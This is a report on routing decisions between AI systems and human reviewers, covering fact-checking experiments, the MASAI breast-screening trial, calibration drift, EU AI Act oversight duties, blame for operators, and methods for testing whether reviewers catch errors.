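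In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each, based on Wikipedia. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Participants also saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which was then one of the leading models and had no web access.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. But they did worse than the AI when its predicted probability of truth was below 33% or above 69%, and better when it was in between. When the predicted probability was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time.

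That September, 2,000 other people tried five policies, with eight statements under each. The researchers had predicted the results from the first group's V.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
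| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points. The largest miss was for people without AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the AI's confident cases were somewhat easier for them too.

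When people decided every case, seeing the AI's assessment raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the others added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A probability near 50% is of little use to people. Sorting the cases therefore achieved nearly all that collaboration could here, without people and AI working together on any case.

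Sorting also saved time. Participants spent about 45 seconds per statement when they judged every statement with the AI's assessment. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest without seeing anything from it, the average over all statements fell to about 16 seconds. For every 1,000 statements, this policy got 14 more right than letting the AI decide everything and took about four and a half hours of people's time, or roughly 19 minutes per extra correct answer. That much time may be justified to catch a false medical claim but not to correct a football score.

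### Why people gave the AI too little weight

Like the radiologists reading chest X-rays, participants gave the AI's confident assessments too little weight, but apparently for a different reason. They trusted the AI about as much as they should have but were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they rated certainly true, 16% were false, and of those they rated certainly false, 29% were true.

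In the radiology study's model, the ideal weight on each source is 1. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.87, while the fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and their own judgment 1.6. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the participants' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI.

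Researchers who compared two studies suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The studies involved very different tasks, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. If they are right, amateurs would need to learn how often their own searches mislead them. Telling them how accurate the AI is would do little good.

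People also put in less effort when the AI seemed sure, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. In this task, the lower effort only modestly reduced the quality of their own information.

### What a better model leaves for people

Because the method needs only V and the AI's probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate what would happen if a newer model replaced GPT-4o. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, web access and ran it on 5,000 of the statements. All the figures for policies involving people are predictions.

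| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see its assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best sorting rule | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements the best rule sends to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, the best rule still sends people about one statement in seven, but their decisions raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points, because people and the machine are about equally accurate on most of those statements. Requiring people to decide every case was slightly better than full automation with the older model, but is more than three points worse with the newer one.

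Even the gain of 0.4 points may be too high, because the estimate assumes that people would do as well on Sol's uncertain cases as they did on GPT-4o's. People in the experiment could search the web but GPT-4o couldn't, so they had information it lacked. If Sol has already searched and its confidence is still low, a person's search will probably help less.

Wrong or ambiguous official answers also limit what such small differences can show. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, and some of the cases left to people may have no clear answer.

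### Sorting scans in breast screening

The largest trial of sorting in medicine used AI to decide how many people looked at each case. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, a program first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

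*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table also includes the rate of cancers found at screening, which comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

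| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reading workload was 44% lower with AI. If workload means the number of readings, only about 12% of scans had a second reader. Radiologists may have saved less than 44% of their time, because the readings no longer done were second readings of lower-risk scans, which are probably quicker to read.

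The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening raised the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. AI-supported screening met this standard, with a ratio between the groups of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The interval includes an 18% increase, although AusDoc's headline says that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12%. The absolute difference was 0.21 per 1,000 women (confidence interval −0.28 to 0.70), according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

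The evidence that AI-supported screening found more cancers is stronger. It found about 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the rise in sensitivity came from extra cancers found at screening. Some of these would otherwise have been found at a later round, so those women got treatment sooner, but others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the extra cancers, which were mostly small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, as a sign of real benefit. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

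At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial did not test selective automation. Unlike the experiment with deliberately wrong mammogram grades, it also did not show whether radiologists caught the program's errors. The AI group differed from the standard group in both the number of readers and the marks on the scans, so the extra cancers could have come from radiologists following correct marks. Radiologists may also have spotted cancers in scans the program scored low, but comparing the groups can't show how often. Testing that would require counting the cancers radiologists found without a mark and the marked ones they wrongly dismissed.

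*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a threshold, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This protects the radiologists' first readings from automation bias, but two radiologists still have to read every scan.

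### Errors the machine makes with confidence

If a screening programme let the AI clear low-scoring scans by itself, nobody would check them for cancer. In the retrospective study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If the same share applied in MASAI, clearing every scan below 10 would have missed about 0.8 of the 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women. A cautious programme would clear only the lowest scores and miss fewer.

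The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of those cancers. But both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so an improved program can still miss the same kind of case. Human readers would also have missed many of these cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) found that 82 of 119 interval cancers had left no visible sign on the earlier scan, even when radiologists looked back for one.

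Even a calibrated machine will get about 100 cases wrong if it decides 10,000 at 99% confidence, and no reviewer will see those errors. That may be acceptable for fact-checking, where the method counts all mistakes equally. But in cancer screening, if missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, the programme should not clear a scan with even a 2% chance of cancer.

### When the confidence scores stop being right

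Sorting works only if the machine's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In the hypothetical example, the machine handled the cases where it had 95% confidence because people got only 88% of them right. If the machine's true accuracy on those cases were 80%, automating them would lower accuracy on them by eight points.

Scores that are calibrated on average can also hide a problem in one group. Suppose the predictions an AI system scores at 95% are right 98% of the time for nine-tenths of patients and 68% of the time for the rest. The scores are calibrated overall, but the smaller group's cases should go to a person. MASAI recorded no data on race or ethnicity, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening*, so the trial can't show whether anything like this happened across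 ethnic groups. It also tested only one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

Moving a program to a new population can make its scores wrong even if it reads scans as well as before. Suppose a program is calibrated in a clinic where 1% of patients have a disease, and a hospital then uses it where 10% do. The odds of disease are 11 times as high there, so a scan marked 5% has about a 37% chance of showing the disease. A rule that safely cleared such scans in the clinic would be dangerous in the hospital.

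*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model that performed poorly in hospitals, though routine use had not revealed the problem. When independent researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 for telling patients with and without sepsis apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate an AI as conditions slowly change. That requires the right answers for a fresh sample of cases, and selective automation tends to prevent the organisation from getting them. If people check only the uncertain cases, the organisation doesn't learn how often the AI is wrong on the confident ones. It can estimate this by having people check some automated cases at random. If they check 300 and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. In cancer screening, though, the right answer may take two years to appear, and the population or the software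 may have changed by then.

### Reviewers who see only the hard cases

Sorting also changes the work that people do. If the machine takes most of the true statements, a larger share of the rest will be false, and reviewers who know this will judge them differently. Agarwal and colleagues analyze a rule in which the AI accepts every statement it rates above 58% and sends the others to people without its assessment. People's predicted accuracy on those cases is 61.2% if their habits are assumed to stay the same, and 65.3% if their changed expectations are taken into account. A designer who used the first figure might automate cases that people would have handled better.

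People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so seeing more real problems may help reviewers stay alert. In MASAI, a radiologist reading alone saw fewer. If about 13% of detected cancers were in the scans that scored below 10, that radiologist would find cancer in only about one scan per 1,000, compared with five per 1,000 in the standard group. The radiologist could probably also tell that the program had rated the scan as lower risk, and people are most likely to miss something under these two conditions.

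The fact-checking experiment can't show how people cope with hard cases over months, because each participant judged only eight statements under each policy. Reviewers who stop seeing ordinary cases might tire faster or lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees would have no easy cases to learn from. The random checks of automated cases could also help with these problems by giving people some ordinary cases to review. Reviewers should not know which cases are checks or what the machine's answer was. Otherwise they may simply approve the confident answers that the checks are supposed to test.

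## Legal duties of human oversight and the question of blame

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices.

### What Article 14 requires

Under *Article 14* of the Act, the design of a high-risk system must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to:

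- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. An organisation could let a machine decide some cases alone if people can effectively oversee how it does so, although other laws may prevent this.

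In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, so it has no clause about the opposite error of rejecting correct predictions. A provider could try to comply by encouraging reviewers to doubt the system, even if they then overturned more right answers than wrong ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred some human error to letting machines take over decisions.

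The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If each independently caught 60% of false matches, only 16% would get past both. But two people looking at the same photograph may make the same mistake, and pairs in Skitka's flight simulator did no better than individuals. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

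Police, migration, border and asylum authorities don't need the second check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In their work, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Who has to act, and by when

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring program, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

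| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Designs the system so that people can oversee it, and identifies any measures the deployer should take | Assigns reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| During use | Receives reports of problems and incidents | Monitors the system, reports serious incidents, and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

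The deployer's duties come from *Article 26*. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the wording of either article but delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

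Duties may be lighter for some products. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including those on oversight, where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where this applies. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which belong to a separate group, so it won't determine how carmakers must monitor drivers.

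In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes their statement that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", so a company can't escape the duties by adding a reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier point to a remaining gap. The Act can exempt a system that isn't meant to replace or influence an assessment a person has already completed, and the provider itself decides whether the exemption applies. The person may still change a sound assessment after seeing the system's answer.

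A draft European standard, published in English by Germany's standards body DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers oversight in more detail. It has sections on reaction times, overloaded reviewers and testing for automation bias. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. But DIN set a comment deadline of 7 October 2026, so the text may still change. The standard is also intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, while the organisation using a system usually sets its reviewers' workload.

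### Why automation bias is hard to prove

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and instructions, while the deployer controls workload, staffing and much of the training. However, only the provider has an explicit duty concerning automation bias. They think courts could plausibly read a similar duty into the deployer's obligation to assign competent, supported reviewers.

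Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't comply with the Act just by showing reviewers a notice that people tend to trust machines too much. The Act requires oversight to be *effective*, so somebody has to check whether the notice worked. General warnings had mixed results in the experiments with invented tissue samples.

It is even harder to prove that bias caused a particular mistake, because a careful reviewer can also miss an error. Suppose careful reviewers miss 20% of a program's errors and biased ones miss 60%, and that half of all reviewers are biased. If a reviewer misses one error, the chance that they are biased rises from 50% to only 75%. It rises to about 98% if they miss six errors out of ten, but a court usually has only the one decision that caused harm.

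Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is currently the only workable kind of proof. An expert could look for signs of inattention in the instructions reviewers received and the time stamps on their decisions. Repeating the work as an experiment would usually cost too much.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, a provider treats a hiring program as fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The program picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer who accepts the list may be following the machine too readily, or may reasonably think that a difference of one candidate in such a small group shows little. EU discrimination law relies less on fixed ratios than on context, so the provider's threshold doesn't settle whether the reviewer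 was wrong.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can make things worse. Of the 41 he examined, some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that officials keep their discretion or that oversight be "meaningful". In his view, people can't reliably do what these policies expect, such as noticing an algorithm's mistakes and overriding only those. Yet the policies reassure the public, so governments adopt flawed algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. When an algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to stop it.

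Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case, and adoption would need democratic approval.

Accountability should lie with whoever can change or withdraw the system. Adding a human reviewer doesn't achieve this, because an official who signs a decision can be asked to explain it but doesn't gain control over the system by signing. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

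A better reply is that people need someone to hear their objections. A benefits claimant may have documents that were never entered into the program, giving a reviewer independent information that officials often lack when they routinely approve decisions. This supports a right of appeal to a person with the power to change the decision, but it doesn't show that officials should also approve every case beforehand. Appeals can't replace other checks, because many people with good grounds never appeal.

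People can also handle situations that designers didn't foresee, as the child-welfare screeners did when a database fault corrupted their scores. The EDPS considers human oversight essential in unforeseen situations, but only if the reviewer has time to react and an interface that makes intervention practical. This doesn't answer Green's question of whether the people in a given system can oversee it.

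The evidence on overrides supports his demand for testing more than it supports a general claim that oversight fails. Most of the bail judges made worse choices than the algorithm, but one in ten did better. His proposal would also need to compare officials' decisions with and without the algorithm. If an agency rejects an algorithm because officials oversee it badly, the same officials may go on making worse decisions without it. Evidence gathered before adoption can also go out of date when the vendor updates the software.

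### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone" when that person takes the moral and legal blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The operator shields the system and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash.

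The idea fits part of the Tempe case. Prosecutors charged the operator of Uber's test car but not Uber, which had given her little support. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone, but she may still have taken more than her fair share of the blame.

Oversight rules could make this more common by naming a person with formal power to intervene. But the EDPS observes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. If a manager questions every override but never an approval, a later finding that the reviewer "could have intervened" is true but misleading.

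### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a program called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it. Where they didn't match, company doctors signed off on refusals in batches, without opening patients' files. Internal documents showed that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

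Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple code-matching technology that didn't use AI and helped the company pay for routine procedures faster. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. That point answers the charge of withholding treatment, but patients could still face a bill, and it doesn't show that a doctor considered their claims.

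Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that failing to check readily accessible evidence may amount to negligence, but they do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. Before calling a reviewer negligent, an investigator should therefore establish that the reviewer could see the evidence, had time to consider it and had the authority to disagree.

Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At two minutes each, it would take 10,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 30 doctors. An individual doctor can't fix that shortage of time by paying closer attention, so much of the responsibility lies with whoever set up the process. But a doctor who signs a medical judgement knowing that they haven't looked at the file is more to blame than an inattentive one. They could refuse to sign, although they might lose their job.

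If the doctor only had to check whether two codes matched, signing quickly would be less troubling because there would be little to judge, but the company should then describe the decision as automated. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and a person's signature does not settle whether a decision falls under that restriction. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

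### Testing oversight in use

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that reviewers have been trained and have a stop button, but finding out whether they catch errors requires observing their work.

The most direct way to test whether a reviewer catches errors is to plant some. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A hospital could occasionally show a radiologist a wrong AI result for a scan whose true result it knows, and correct the record before it affects a patient. This would measure how often the radiologist catches errors, which an ordinary record of approvals can't show.

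Planted errors have to be rare and realistic, which makes the test slow. If one case in 500 contains a planted error and a reviewer handles 100 cases a day, the reviewer will take 100 working days to see 20 planted errors. A reviewer who catches 12 of the 20 has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Planting more errors would give an answer sooner, but the higher error rate might make the reviewer more alert than usual. Pooling results across reviewers avoids raising the error rate but provides little information about any one reviewer. The test also needs cases where the machine is right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

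Override records are easier to collect because the system can log them automatically. But, as with drug alerts, the override rate alone doesn't show how well people are checking, so someone has to find out whether a sample of both overrides and approvals was correct. The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs could be too short for this. In cancer screening, the right answer may not be known for two years, and a deployer that deleted its logs after six months could no longer tell what the reviewer had seen. The Act requires a longer period where the system's purpose calls for it, so the deployer should keep logs long enough to check these decisions.

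The time spent on each case is useful mainly for identifying cases that weren't properly reviewed. If opening the file takes ten seconds, a doctor who approves a refusal in one second hasn't read it. A long time proves much less, because the reviewer may have left the screen open while doing something else. Averages can also hide instant approvals among careful reviews, so an auditor needs the time for each case and a record of whether the reviewer opened the evidence. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can wait before clicking. The records are therefore most useful for deciding which cases to examine more closely. For example, a second person could review some of the fastest approvals without seeing the machine's answer.
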